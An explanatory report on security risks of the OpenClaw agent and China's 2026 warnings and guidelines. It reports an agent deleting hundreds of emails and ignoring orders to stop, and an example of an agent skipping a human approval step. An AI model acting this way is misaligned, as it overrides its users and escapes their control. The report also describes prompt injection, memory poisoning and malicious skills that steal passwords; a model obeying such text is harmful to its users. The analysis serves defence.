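An agent can refuse most malicious requests and still have a serious flaw in its code. In May, the Chinese security company 360 used its own AI agent to look for such flaws in OpenClaw and ten related products. 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026) lists 23 vulnerabilities, including four in OpenClaw, a medium-severity one in QClaw, and a high-severity one in AutoClaw that let an attacker run commands remotely.

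QClaw therefore looks much better in this review than in the April evaluation, but the two measure different things, and vulnerability counts again depend on how hard people looked. 360 also surveyed five products based on OpenClaw and found that they commonly used it as their core and added features around it. Its more useful finding is that the latest version of one unnamed business product still contained an old OpenClaw component with an unfixed flaw that let attackers bypass the login check. Even users who install every update to such a product remain exposed until its developer adds OpenClaw's fix.

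360's agent also found that OpenClaw checked whether the owner had approved a script, but not whether someone had changed it afterwards, so an attacker could replace an approved script with a harmful one. The script check in version 2.0 addresses this problem.

IBM researchers reviewed OpenClaw's February code and design in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, also from May. They did not run a penetration test, which is an authorised attempt to break into a system, on OpenClaw. They found that its protection relied mainly on lists of permitted people, tools and actions. An owner can set these permissions for the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, and complicated rules determine which setting takes priority.

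This gives owners precise control but makes mistakes likely. For example, an owner might block a tool in one setting without realising that another still allows it. OpenClaw's automatic audit may not flag the mistake, because each rule can be valid even if the combination is not what the owner wanted.

The IBM researchers also identified a risk in running the agent outside a sandbox with its user's rights, because it can then access its own program files and settings. A hidden instruction could, in theory, make it turn off its security features. If the user's account can also make administrator changes without a password, the agent could change the passwords of other accounts and give an attacker lasting control of the machine. Fixing individual bugs would not remove this risk, but running the agent in a sandbox or under an account with few rights would limit it.

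In 2025, the IBM team carried out the paper's two penetration tests on proprietary products, an assistant that fixes software bugs and a platform for building agents. The team ran its own commands on the systems hosting both. The first product allowed only certain commands, but some of those could start other programs, a flaw similar to those in OpenClaw's command checks. Stricter company reviews had not prevented weaknesses like those in open-source agents.

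## Chinese warnings and restrictions before the guidelines

Chinese authorities first warned about OpenClaw three months before the May guidelines. In their published warnings, they explained how to run it more safely but did not ban the public from using it. Staff at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks faced stricter limits, according to people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### The warnings in order

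The first warning came from MIIT, one of the three bodies that later issued the guidelines. The ministry runs the NVDB, a platform that collects reports of software flaws and is separate from the CNNVD, the source of Xinhua's 111 records. On 5 February, according to Huanqiu, the NVDB warned that some copies of OpenClaw carried a high risk of attacks and leaks because of default or poorly chosen settings.

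According to StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw's Security Risks*, the ministry had found people running the software with inadequate protection. It asked organisations to check what they had exposed to the public internet and to control who could log in. Channel Africa's *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent* notes that the warning was not a ban.

Most of the warnings came in March, after OpenClaw had become a craze. On 8 March Xinhua posted on WeChat an introduction to the software with a risk warning, as Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026) reported. Six official notices followed between 10 and 22 March.

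| Date (2026) | Issuing body | Addressees | Main risks named | Action asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | MIIT's NVDB | Organisations using OpenClaw | Attacks and leaks through weak settings | Check public exposure, control access |
| 10 March | CNCERT/CC | Organisations and individuals | Prompt injection, mistaken actions, malicious skills, vulnerabilities | Isolate the agent, restrict skills, install fixes |
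| 11 March | MIIT's NVDB | Party and government bodies, businesses, individuals | Separate risks for office, technical, personal and trading use | Follow "six dos and six don'ts" |
| 12 March | National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center | Industrial companies | Loss of control over production | Keep the agent away from control networks |
| 13 March | Ministry of Public Security centre | Users in general | Weak design and defaults, malicious skills | Update, limit network access and commands |
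| 17 March | Ministry of State Security | Users in general | Takeover, data theft, fraud | Limit permissions, encrypt data, keep logs |
| 22 March | CNCERT/CC and the Cyber Security Association of China | Ordinary users, organisations, cloud providers, developers | Unsafe deployment and operation | Different advice for each group |
| 31 March | TC260 (draft) | Individuals and organisations using open-source agents | Unsafe deployment, unapproved agents | Follow security measures from installation to removal |
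| 22 April | National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center | Users in general | Counterfeit skills | Inspect skills, keep the agent separate |

On 1 April the patent office added a narrower warning that using agents to write patent applications could create several risks, according to Huanqiu. On 10 April an industry alliance published a guide for companies that supply or use OpenClaw-type agents, as GMT8 Press' *OpenClaw Class Intelligent Agent Deployment Risk Management Guide* (2026) reported. Tencent's cloud business, which sells access to OpenClaw, was one of the guide's main authors.

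### What the March notices asked for

CNCERT/CC works under the CAC (Trivium China, *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy*, 2026). Huanqiu republished the full text of CNCERT/CC's 10 March notice, and Jiang reported on the notice in English the same evening (*China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*, 2026). Three of the four risks in the notice involve an attacker. The other is that the agent misunderstands its user and deletes emails or important business data.

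At about the same time, Huanqiu retold one user's account of such a mistake. The user asked OpenClaw to suggest emails in a work mailbox to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing without permission. It deleted hundreds of emails and ignored repeated orders to stop. A programmer in Shenzhen reported having an API key stolen and, on the third day after installation, receiving a bill for 12,000 yuan (about $1,700) of model use. Both accounts come from the users themselves, so they are weaker evidence than an investigated incident.

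CNCERT/CC advised people to keep the management port off the public internet, run the agent in a container, log its actions and avoid storing keys as plain text. It also told them to install fixes promptly but to turn off automatic updates for skills. Old versions of OpenClaw have known flaws, and an automatic update to a skill can replace a harmless package with a malicious one.

MIIT's platform published more detailed advice the next day, which it had prepared with agent suppliers and security companies. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarises it in English as "six dos and six don'ts". The full Chinese text, which Huanqiu republished, first describes four uses of OpenClaw and the risks of each:

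- **Office work.** A malicious skill could let an attacker spread through the company's network. The platform recommended a separate network segment and said companies should not allow unapproved agents on their internal networks.
- **Software development and maintenance.** An attacker could take over equipment or learn how the network is arranged. The agent should preferably run in a virtual machine or sandbox, without administrator rights.
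- **Personal assistance.** Excessive permissions could let the agent read, change or delete any file. Owners should give it only the folders it needs.
- **Financial trading.** False information in the agent's memory could cause bad trades, and an agent out of control could place order after order. The platform asked for human review and an emergency mechanism to stop trading.

The six pairs of instructions then cover updates, internet exposure, permissions, skills, deceptive websites and long-term maintenance. The advice on skills is unusually precise. People should avoid any skill whose instructions include downloading a ZIP file, running a shell script or entering a password. Following this advice would have ruled out most of the early malicious skills Koi found on ClawHub.

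The advice on deceptive websites is much harder to follow. It tells users not to read untrusted documents, but an agent that sorts its owner's email reads documents from strangers every day.

The industrial research centre's notice, published by Huanqiu on 12 March, is the strictest of these texts. It says that companies should in principle not give OpenClaw system-level permissions, though they can grant high-level permissions after a security assessment and approval. It also forbids connecting the agent directly to an industrial control network. The centre worried that an agent on an operator's workstation could ignore valid orders, send wrong ones and damage machinery.

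The Ministry of Public Security's centre supplied the most figures, in an alert of 13 March that Huanqiu reproduced in full. The centre counted 258 vulnerabilities disclosed in OpenClaw up to then. Of 82 recent ones, 12 were critical, 21 high, 47 medium and two low. Critical and high flaws made up 40 per cent of the 82, close to the share in the CVE lists from April. The centre also reported that 336 of 3,016 skills on ClawHub, or about 11 per cent, contained malicious code, and that 2.9 per cent of skills fetched outside material to execute while running.

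This centre advised users to let the agent run only commands on an approved list. That reduces the danger, but OpenClaw's command check was among the parts of the software with the most security advisories that spring.

The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, published a safety manual four days later. MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026) summarises it. Most of the manual's advice repeats the earlier notices, but it also warns that a hijacked agent could spread misinformation or help commit fraud, which would harm people who had never installed OpenClaw.

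### Limits on state agencies, state-owned companies and banks

On 11 March, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices about OpenClaw in recent days. The Star republished the article in full as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because the notices were not public.

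Their accounts describe several rules. The notices warned organisations against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some employees, including those at state-run banks and some government agencies, were not allowed to install it on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network. One source said that the ban also covered the families of military personnel. Other notices required only prior approval. Several organisations told staff who had already installed the software to report it to their superiors for checks and possible removal.

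Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports only that the central government warned agencies and state companies not to install OpenClaw. It is therefore too simple to call this a national ban on OpenClaw in government, as the headline does.

Outside confirmation is limited. Parashuraman (2026), summarising Bloomberg's article for Reuters, wrote that Reuters could not immediately verify it. MIIT and the commission that supervises state-owned companies did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions. Invezz's *China warns state staff over OpenClaw AI agent security risks* (2026) attributes a similar account to Reuters, including advice to some employees not to install OpenClaw on personal devices they used for work. The notices very probably existed, but there is no good basis for saying how many organisations received one or faced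 an outright ban.

The published documents also suggest that some official use continued. On 11 March, MIIT advised Party and government bodies on how to protect themselves while using OpenClaw. AIIA (2026), the April guide from the industry alliance, describes trials in finance, manufacturing and government on isolated internal networks with minimal permissions. Such trials would be possible under an approval requirement but not under a ban covering every state body.

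The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state university, set technical rules in *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查* ("Checking the network security risks of OpenClaw and other open-source AI agents"). Under these rules, users should check whether port 18789 is open to the campus network, set an access token of at least 32 random characters, and run the agent under a separate account with few rights. They must not give it university passwords, bank details or secret research data.

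At its annual technology conference, the People's Bank of China publicly called for "proactive yet prudent" management of AI in finance, Tom's Hardware reports. The statement covered AI in general and set no rule for OpenClaw.

### The guidance of 22 March

CNCERT/CC issued further guidance on 22 March, jointly with the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry body. It was the first of the national notices to set out separate duties for ordinary users, organisations, cloud providers and developers.

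According to Xinhua, ordinary users should install OpenClaw on a dedicated device, in a virtual machine or in a container, and keep it off their everyday work computer. They should keep it up to date and not run it as an administrator. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) also reports advice not to store or process sensitive personal data in OpenClaw.

A user who strictly followed that last recommendation could hardly use OpenClaw to manage daily life, which is what many people want an assistant for. To move a dentist's appointment, for example, the agent has to read a calendar and a mailbox, and both contain personal data. The user could still have it research a holiday or write a program.

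Cloud providers should assess and strengthen the servers they rent out, build in security tools, and protect customers' data and the software they obtain from others. This advice could protect far more people than advice to individuals, because one provider's standard installation may serve thousands of customers.

Xinhua mentions only "tailored security best practices" for organisations and developers. The blog Sharp Digital lists technical measures from the guidance that mostly suit those two groups. The measures include remote access only through a VPN (an encrypted connection to a private network), lists of approved internet addresses, detailed logs, strict limits on files and reviews of third-party skills.

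### What the main precautions prevent

The notices repeatedly recommend isolation, limited permissions and keeping the gateway off the public internet. These precautions address different risks. Bloomberg cites a researcher's term, the "lethal trifecta", for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker generally needs an agent with all three to steal data through prompt injection.

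Keeping the gateway off the public internet stops strangers from finding it with a scan and trying stolen tokens or known flaws. This removes none of the three conditions, because the agent itself still fetches web pages and emails. It can therefore still encounter the hidden web-page instructions described in CNCERT/CC's warning, which The Hacker News (2026) also reported.

Isolation limits the private data an agent can reach, but the agent can still use any account it logs in to. If the agent runs on a separate computer on the same home or office network, an attacker may be able to reach other machines from it, so MIIT's platform also recommended a separate network segment. A container offers less protection if its settings let the agent escape. Several OpenClaw flaws also made escape possible.

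Limiting an agent's permissions can address any of the three conditions, depending on which permission the owner removes. An agent that can read the calendar but cannot send messages has no easy way to pass on what it reads. Limits also help when no attacker is involved. In the case of the deleted emails, an agent with read-only access to the mailbox could not have deleted anything.

However, the agent can misuse any permission it keeps. To answer the clinic, it needs permission to send email, and a hidden instruction may make it send the wrong message. Requiring the owner to approve each message removes much of this risk, as long as the owner reads each one before approving it.

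Updates have a similar limit. Huanqiu quotes Wei Liang, vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an MIIT research institute, as saying that updating to the latest version fixes known vulnerabilities but does not remove the risk. The later tests of hidden instructions support that view because they did not rely on an unfixed bug.

### TC260's practice guide

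The March notices were lists of advice compiled within days. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, tried to write a more systematic guide to the same subject. On 31 March it published a draft whose title referred to "openclaw-type intelligent agents", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026). The public had until 15 April to comment.

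MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) describes a draft that covers an agent's installation, configuration, use and removal. The March notices contained little about removal, although an owner may delete the program but forget the stored conversations or the keys that still give access to other services.

Further measures cover cloud security and the supply chain, which for OpenClaw includes the program itself, its skills and the other software it uses. The draft also asks organisations to manage "shadow agents", which employees install without approval. If an accountant connects OpenClaw to the company mailbox to save time on invoices and the IT department does not know, the department cannot update the agent, restrict it or withdraw its access when the accountant leaves. Trivium China's *TC260 drafts OpenClaw guidelines* (2026) leads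 with this problem.

The draft covered individuals and organisations that deploy open-source agents themselves, but excluded commercial systems. The exclusion makes practical sense because customers of a managed service cannot change most of its settings, but it probably left out products such as QClaw and KimiClaw, which had both done worse than OpenClaw in the April evaluation.

A final version appeared on 1 July, almost two months after the May guidelines. Its title now refers to "intelligent agents" in general instead of OpenClaw. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026) lists this version as the result of the March consultation.

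The final guide also starts earlier in the process, covering assessment, preparation, deployment, use and suspension, according to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026). An organisation should assess an agent before using it, strengthen its security before deployment and restrict its permissions throughout. When the agent goes out of service, the organisation should securely erase all its data.

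Summaries of the final guide differ on its audience. MLex describes it as guidance for companies, but USITO, an American technology trade group in Beijing, says in *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* that it is for both individuals and organisations. Neither summary mentions the exclusion of commercial products. The guide's broader title is weak evidence that TC260 may have dropped that exclusion.

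MLex also writes that the guide "requires" these steps, as a regulation would, but the preface to another TC260 practice guide, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026) ("Security guidance for AI applications: general rules"), describes the series as technical documents that publicise standards and offer practical guidance. USITO says the agent guide follows China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. Those laws are binding, so a company that ignored the guide could still face penalties if it leaked its customers' data.

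On 29 July, TC260 published two more drafts, one on browsers with built-in AI and the other on how agents interact, with comments open until 12 August. USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026) says they address companies that provide browsers, agent services and tools. They therefore cover part of the commercial market that the March draft left out.

### Local subsidies and national warnings

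While national bodies were warning about OpenClaw, local governments were offering money to businesses that built on it. Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026) reports that CNCERT/CC's notice followed the local incentives and the spread of the software. Shenzhen's Longgang district was still collecting comments on subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for OpenClaw applications when MIIT's platform published its instructions. Qi's (2026) article on the dangers, *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent*, opens with the support from Shenzhen and Hefei.

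The two policies do not directly contradict each other, because the subsidies were mainly for private companies, while the reported bans and approval rules applied to state bodies. A start-up in Longgang could accept a subsidy, run OpenClaw on an isolated server and follow all of MIIT's advice.

Subsidies reward companies for building products quickly, but most of the official precautions take time and reduce what an agent can do. Tom's Hardware quotes Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China as saying that adoption of OpenClaw and similar tools was "still outpacing" Chinese regulators.

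The clearest tension was within government. Huanqiu reported in March that some regions had already begun using OpenClaw in public services. At about the same time, other state offices were telling staff to report it for possible removal.

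## The security requirements in the guidelines

Ten of the 38 clauses in the May guidelines (5 to 14) deal with security. Clause 2, in the part on technical foundations, also covers tools for detecting agents that misbehave. Most of these clauses describe work to be done, such as writing standards or developing technology, and only a few describe how an agent must behave. None is as precise as MIIT's advice in March to avoid any skill that tells the user to enter a password.

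### What the verbs commit people to

The Chinese sentences in clause 2 begin with a verb and have no stated subject. In Sinocism's bilingual text, the sentence on security tools starts with 发展 ("develop"), which could apply to a ministry, a university or a software company. English translations can make such wording sound stricter. For 坚持安全可控 ("adhere to safety and controllability") in the principles, Sinocism has "we will adhere to" and Geopolitechs has "efforts shall adhere to". A reader used to English contracts could read "shall" as a legal duty, but the Chinese phrase has no equivalent word.

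The main verbs are a better guide. Those in the table come from the Geopolitechs translation, which largely agrees with a more literal translation in a repost of the Geopolitechs article.

| Clause | Subject | Who is named | Main verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tools against improper behaviour | Nobody | Develop |
| 5 | Values and dependence | "Professional institutions" | Research, prevent |
| 6 | Who decides what | Nobody | Define, ensure |
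| 7 | Limits on behaviour, records | Nobody | Develop, explore |
| 8 | Built-in security | Nobody | Research, improve, explore |
| 9 | Supply chain | Nobody | Develop standards, strengthen, explore |
| 10 | Misuse and human review | Nobody | Improve, strengthen |
| 11 | Stricter and lighter treatment | Cyberspace authorities and sector regulators | Determine, implement |
| 12 | Outside testing and certification | The industry, for monitoring tools | Strengthen, carry out, promote |
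| 13 | Industry rules | Associations, large companies, platforms, service providers | Encourage, guide |
| 14 | Credit evaluation | Industry organisations, developers, platforms, service providers | Guide, encourage |

Clause 6 has the strongest wording because "ensure" describes a result, namely that the agent stays within what its user authorised. Clauses 7 to 9 use "explore", which doesn't commit anyone to a result, for traceable records, a security evaluation system and shared warnings, all of which would help outsiders check an agent. Clause 11 is the only security clause that assigns a task to a named authority. The others are probably addressed to developers, since the CAC told the press that the clauses on permissions and behaviour should guide product development.

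The Cyberspace Administration of China also told reporters that the document clearly marks out "bottom lines and red lines" for agents, but the security clauses contain no list of forbidden actions. The closest they come to a red line is the rule in clause 6 that an agent must not exceed its user's authorisation.

### Decisions, limits and records

Clause 6 divides decisions into three classes: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make itself. Even for the last class, users keep the right to know what the agent decides and have the final say.

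The clause gives no examples. In its commentary, Geopolitechs asks whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files or send emails to customers. For the dentist's appointment, one sensible division would let the agent read the calendar alone, require approval for the email to the clinic, and leave any cancellation fee to the user. But a company could put all three actions in the class that requires approval, ask for one general authorisation during installation, and still say it followed the clause.

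The lawyer Maggie Meng points out in *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives* that users of OpenClaw-type agents often authorise them only vaguely, for example by granting system permissions. The agent may then read documents and keys that the user never mentioned.

How much clause 6 helps against prompt injection also depends on what "authorisation" means. In the example of the newsletter with the hidden line about tulips, the owner had connected the calendar but had asked only for a summary of the morning's email. The agent stayed within its authorisation when it added the calendar entry if the word means technical permission, but exceeded it if the word means the task the owner set. The second reading would protect users much better but is harder to program, because the software has to judge what belongs to a task.

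The user's "final say" is also unclear. An agent that asked before every step would not be deciding anything by itself, so for autonomous decisions the phrase presumably means that the user can stop or reverse them. A user can undo a calendar entry, but not an email that has already reached a customer or a payment that has left the account.

Meng compares the clause with China's Personal Information Protection Law, which already requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair and lets people refuse them. Clause 6 goes further because an agent acts on its decisions, but the clause does not settle who is liable. According to Meng, some companies' terms treat the user as the principal and the software as the user's legal agent, which makes the user responsible for everything it does. Under such terms, a company could cite the user's final say as a reason to make the user pay for a mistake.

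Clause 7 calls for embedded rules and "behavioural fences", in Meng's wording, to keep agents lawful in public, private and specialised settings. One such fence could be a program outside the model that blocks any attempt to open the browser's saved passwords, whatever the model writes. A rule could also be a sentence in the model's instructions, but this would be much weaker because a model can flag a risk and still carry out a malicious instruction. The clause covers both kinds of rule, with no preference for either.

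The second half of clause 7 suggests exploring blockchain for recording what agents do in important applications. Blockchain links records so that later changes to them can be detected. Meng takes the provision to include logs that companies can keep and trace, which would help establish who was responsible for a mistake.

The clause does not specify how long to keep such records, what they should contain or who may read them. These gaps matter because a full log of an agent's work on a mailbox would contain private correspondence, and a log that nobody can alter may be difficult to delete.

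Clause 5 belongs to the same group but has little to do with OpenClaw's security problems. It calls for research into laws and ethical rules, and for measures to keep agents from spreading harmful values or making children and elderly people emotionally dependent on them. Binding rules already cover part of this. The April regulations on AI services that imitate human companionship, in effect since 15 July, forbid providers from offering minors virtual intimate relationships, according to Meng.

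### Security inside the agent and in its supply chain

Clause 8, on an agent's built-in security, calls for research on protecting data, detecting attacks and managing permissions. It lists five dangers: data poisoning, privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms, system vulnerabilities and loss of control. Data poisoning means corrupting the information a system learns from or relies on. A malicious rule that an attacker plants in OpenClaw's long-term memory would probably count as data poisoning.

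The translations differ on two terms in this clause. The more literal one has "operational instability" where the other has loss of operational control, which Meng's reading supports. It also has "password protection" where the other has "cryptographic safeguards". Password protection would apply directly to gateways whose owners set no access token. Cryptography seems likelier because the term appears in a list of technologies for research. If so, the clause does not mention password protection, the simplest defence against strangers.

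Loss of control does not require an attacker. Meng gives the example of an office agent that is told to improve efficiency and then blocks some notifications or bypasses a human approval step. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think people can contain such problems with hard limits, including caps on computing power and spending, restricted access and a way to shut the system down. Such limits would be easy to measure. A spending cap of 100 yuan a day would have kept the Shenzhen programmer's bill small. The clause sets no such limit and does not require users to set one.

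The guidelines do not give developers a deadline for fixing vulnerabilities. A company could leave a serious flaw unfixed for months and still claim to be improving its security, as long as it was working on better detection.

The tools in clause 2 are supposed to detect improper behaviour, intervene, block it and recover from it. The clause mentions two kinds of detection. The first looks for adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong. A hidden instruction in an email could be treated as one. The second looks for abnormal behaviour, such as an invoice-sorting agent suddenly opening the browser's password store.

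This kind of detection works best when the attack looks unusual. If a hidden instruction makes the agent send one ordinary-looking email to the wrong person, that email may resemble hundreds of legitimate ones. Recovery is useful even when detection comes late. For example, a good backup could have restored the emails that OpenClaw deleted against its owner's orders. The clause does not set a detection rate or a time limit for recovery.

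Clause 9 extends security to the models, interfaces and extension tools an agent uses, and calls for standards that cover development, deployment, use and maintenance. It does not use the word "skill", but a skill is an extension tool in any ordinary sense, and Meng lists skills among the outside components that can make an agent dangerous.

Maintenance is especially important for products built on OpenClaw, which keep its old flaws until their developers add the fixes. A standard could require suppliers to list the open-source components they use and to add fixes within a set number of days. Clause 9 provides for standards but doesn't specify either requirement.

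Ma reports in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* that the authorities have approved eight related standards, in the form of national guidance documents, on connections between agents. They cover subjects including identity codes, identity management and how agents call tools. More than 30 organisations, including Huawei and Tsinghua University, helped to write them. The first pilot users joined in December 2025, so the work began before the guidelines. Reliable identities would help an agent recognise an impostor, but would not show whether a tool from a correctly identified supplier is safe.

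The shared warnings in clause 9 could help with skills that a security company has already exposed, such as omnicogg, which remained available for weeks after JFrog identified it. A warning would have shortened that period only if the registry had acted on it, which the clause does not require.

Clause 10 also addresses people who use agents to cause harm. It lists automated attacks, privacy violations, false information and online fraud. It calls for routine risk monitoring, joint review by people and machines, and ways to block harmful actions. The clause would cover the skills described in CNCERT/CC's June warning that were openly advertised as bypassing a model's safety limits. Meng reads the clause as giving humans, including people other than the user, ultimate control over an agent. On that reading, an employer or a platform could also stop the agent.

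The clause does not specify which actions a person should review. If every action needs review, the review may achieve little, because users tire of the requests and approve everything. Reviewing only payments, deletions and messages to new recipients would be more practical.

### How strictly regulators treat different uses

Under Clause 11, an agent's treatment depends on where people use it and how much harm it could do. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the sector's regulator decide which uses to allow. They can then require testing, recalls and filing, which means registering a product with the authorities and giving them information about it. According to Meng, Chinese providers already file generative AI services that could influence public opinion.

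For everyday life, entertainment and routine office work, the clause relies on companies to test their own compliance and report information, on industry self-regulation, and on what the more literal translation calls "distribution platform management". App stores and skill registries would therefore do much of the checking for ordinary users. Experience with ClawHub suggests that they will catch many malicious skills but miss some.

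Clause 11 does not name any sensitive sectors. Geopolitechs sensibly expects stricter rules the closer an agent gets to finance, healthcare, government services, the courts, transport, energy or public security. Clause 3 names healthcare, transport, media and public security, but as areas for mandatory standards. Finance is not on that list, but regulators may still be strict with banks' agents.

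General-purpose agents are hard to classify under this system because the same copy of OpenClaw can summarise emails and trade shares. An office agent may also have full rights on a laptop, while a hospital agent may only read appointment times. Regulators could use the potential-harm criterion to treat the office agent more strictly, but the clause's examples put routine office work in the low-risk group. The clause sets no threshold for permissions, number of users or transaction size above which an agent would move to the stricter group.

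Filing and recall also suit commercial products better than open-source ones. Tencent can withdraw a faulty version of QClaw or send its users an update, but nobody can recall the copies of OpenClaw that people have downloaded. Regulators could, however, ask Chinese cloud companies to stop offering a faulty version for installation. Meng notes that when OpenClaw runs on a user's own machine, it and the model service may have different providers, so it is hard to say who is responsible. It is also unclear who would file the software with the authorities.

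### Outside tests, industry rules and credit ratings

Clause 12 is meant to create a market for services that check agents. It calls for more companies that monitor risks, run tests, give advice and issue certificates, and for testers to recognise one another's results. Users could consult the findings when choosing an agent. Outside the sensitive sectors, no clause requires agents to be tested before they are sold.

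Under the clause, outside testers should assess an agent's functions, performance, quality and compliance. The list omits security, although compliance could include it and the same clause mentions risk monitoring. Testers would also need a common method to rely on one another's results. In the tests of hidden instructions, OpenClaw's results varied widely with the model, the cases and the definition of success. A useful certificate would have to name the model, version and settings, all of which a cloud company can change quickly.

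Clause 13 encourages industry associations and large companies to write joint rules on functional compliance, algorithms, intellectual property and fair competition. Security is again not a separate item. Platforms and service providers should set fair terms that clearly assign responsibility. The clause also calls for public education about the risks of agents, which could help beginners like those who queued for Tencent's engineers in March.

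Such industry rules already existed. The China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) took effect on 10 October 2025, six weeks before Steinberger first published OpenClaw. The April guide from AIIA applies the principles of trustworthy operations, controllable permissions and traceable risks to OpenClaw-type agents, and includes a self-check for deployment, use and removal. Companies that build agents know where the agents are weak, so their involvement is useful, but they also have a reason to write rules that their products already satisfy.

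Clause 14 proposes voluntary credit evaluation, which would rate companies' conduct in four areas: abuse of technology, pushing users into purchases, false advertising and concealing information about defects. The last is the most relevant to software vulnerabilities, because a supplier that knew about an unfixed OpenClaw flaw in its product and did not disclose it could receive a poor rating.

The commission-earning skill money-radar fits the second category well. Its publisher would be unlikely to have volunteered for a rating. The scheme could still influence established suppliers if large customers started asking for a rating before buying.

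### Support for open-source agents

Clause 34, in the part on building an industry, encourages companies, universities and research institutes to join open-source projects on agent frameworks, interfaces and tools. It also calls for Chinese open-source communities to focus more on agents and make them work with open-source chips, operating systems and models. Its stated aims are compatibility and greater international influence.

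The government therefore aims to make open-source agents safer while promoting their development. The guidelines contain no ban on them and no advice to switch to commercial products. The support for development could just as well help Chinese projects that compete with OpenClaw, so it isn't an endorsement of OpenClaw.

Clause 34 sets no security conditions. A university could join a project that had no procedure for reporting vulnerabilities and still do what the clause encourages. Any protection would have to come from the standards planned in clause 3 and the supply-chain measures in clause 9. More contributors could also find more flaws, as Tencent's Keen Security Lab appears to have done in OpenClaw.

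### Matching the clauses to the risks

The guidelines do not refer to prompt injection, skills or exposed gateways by name, so matching them to OpenClaw's problems requires some interpretation.

| Risk | Closest clauses | What they could lead to | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code flaws | 8, 9, 12, 14 | Better testing, warnings about flaws, poor ratings for companies that hide them | A deadline for fixes |
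| Exposed installations | 8, 9 | Safe default settings in deployment standards | Any rule on internet access or login tokens |
| Prompt injection | 2, 6, 7, 10 | Detection of hidden instructions, limits outside the model, human review | A test that an agent has to pass |
| Malicious skills | 9, 10, 11, 13 | Checks on extension tools, shared warnings, rules for registries | Who checks a skill, and how quickly it must disappear |
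| Excessive permissions | 6, 7, 8 | Narrower access and clearer authorisation | A default set of permissions |

Of the five risks, the guidelines address excessive permissions most directly, because clause 6 sets a rule on authorisation and clause 8 includes permission management. This fits the CAC's stated concern about agents' broad permissions. Tighter permissions would also reduce the damage from the other four risks, since an intruder who takes over a restricted agent can do less with it.

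The guidelines cover exposed installations the least. They don't repeat CNCERT/CC's March advice to keep the management port off the public internet, and they don't explain how to close an open gateway. The omission is understandable in a document that also covers hospital software and cleaning robots.

Later guidance is more practical than "enhance intrinsic security" because it lists steps a person can check off. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner drew on TC260's July guide for the checklist in PCPD (2026), which advises users to choose an agent with built-in protection, get the installation file from an official source, check that the file is genuine and complete, and look at recent news about the project.

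### A counterfeit skill on an office computer

Suppose an accountant installs OpenClaw on a work laptop without telling the IT department, then adds a counterfeit of a popular skill for sorting invoices. The skill sorts the invoices correctly, but on first use its script also downloads a Trojan that collects the saved passwords, including the company's bank login, and sends them to an attacker. The National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center described this method of attack in April.

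Before installation, the main protection would come from the registry that offers the skill. Sorting invoices is routine office work, so under clause 11 neither the agent nor the skill would normally need official testing first. Clause 9 calls for stronger security management of extension tools, and under clause 13 distribution platforms should set fair rules. Neither clause requires a registry to scan every skill, verify who uploaded it or reject skills that download other programs. Under clause 12, the accountant might have found a test report on OpenClaw, but the clause covers tests of agents and does not mention individual skills.

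Clause 6 applies as soon as the skill runs. The accountant authorised it to sort invoices, not to collect passwords, so collecting them exceeds the authorisation on any reasonable reading. It is less clear whose authorisation counts. The accountant is the agent's user, but the employer owns the laptop and the bank account. Meng says outsiders would struggle to identify who is responsible for such a "shadow agent". The clause gives the user the final say and does not mention an employer.

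The technical measures in clauses 2, 7 and 8 could still stop the theft. A behavioural limit could prevent the script from downloading a program, or a detection tool could flag an invoice skill that opens the password store. Under clause 10, a person might have to approve the download, but an accountant with 80 invoices to sort might well click yes. The clauses do not specify what share of attacks the tools must catch, how many false alarms are acceptable or which actions need a person's approval.

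Limits that apply only to the agent must stop the Trojan before it runs as a separate program, because they no longer affect it after that. The remaining defences are then those of any office computer, such as antivirus software and an account without administrator rights.

After the theft, the traceable records in clause 7 could show which skill ran and when, provided the Trojan could not delete them. But the clause calls for these records only in important applications, and sorting invoices may not qualify. The recovery tools in clause 2 could remove the Trojan and restore damaged files, but the company would still have to change the stolen passwords before the attacker used them.

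Other companies might have installed the same skill. Clause 9 calls for timely alerts, which could prompt them to remove it. But the clause sets no deadline, so a registry could take two months to warn its users and still say that it had met the standard. Clause 11 mentions recalls only for sensitive sectors and key industries, so the same infected skill would be more likely to be recalled if the accountant worked for a bank than for a furniture shop. If the registry had known about the malware and concealed it, it could miss out on a good rating under clause 14, but only if it had joined the voluntary scheme.

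## What prompted the guidelines and how they are enforced

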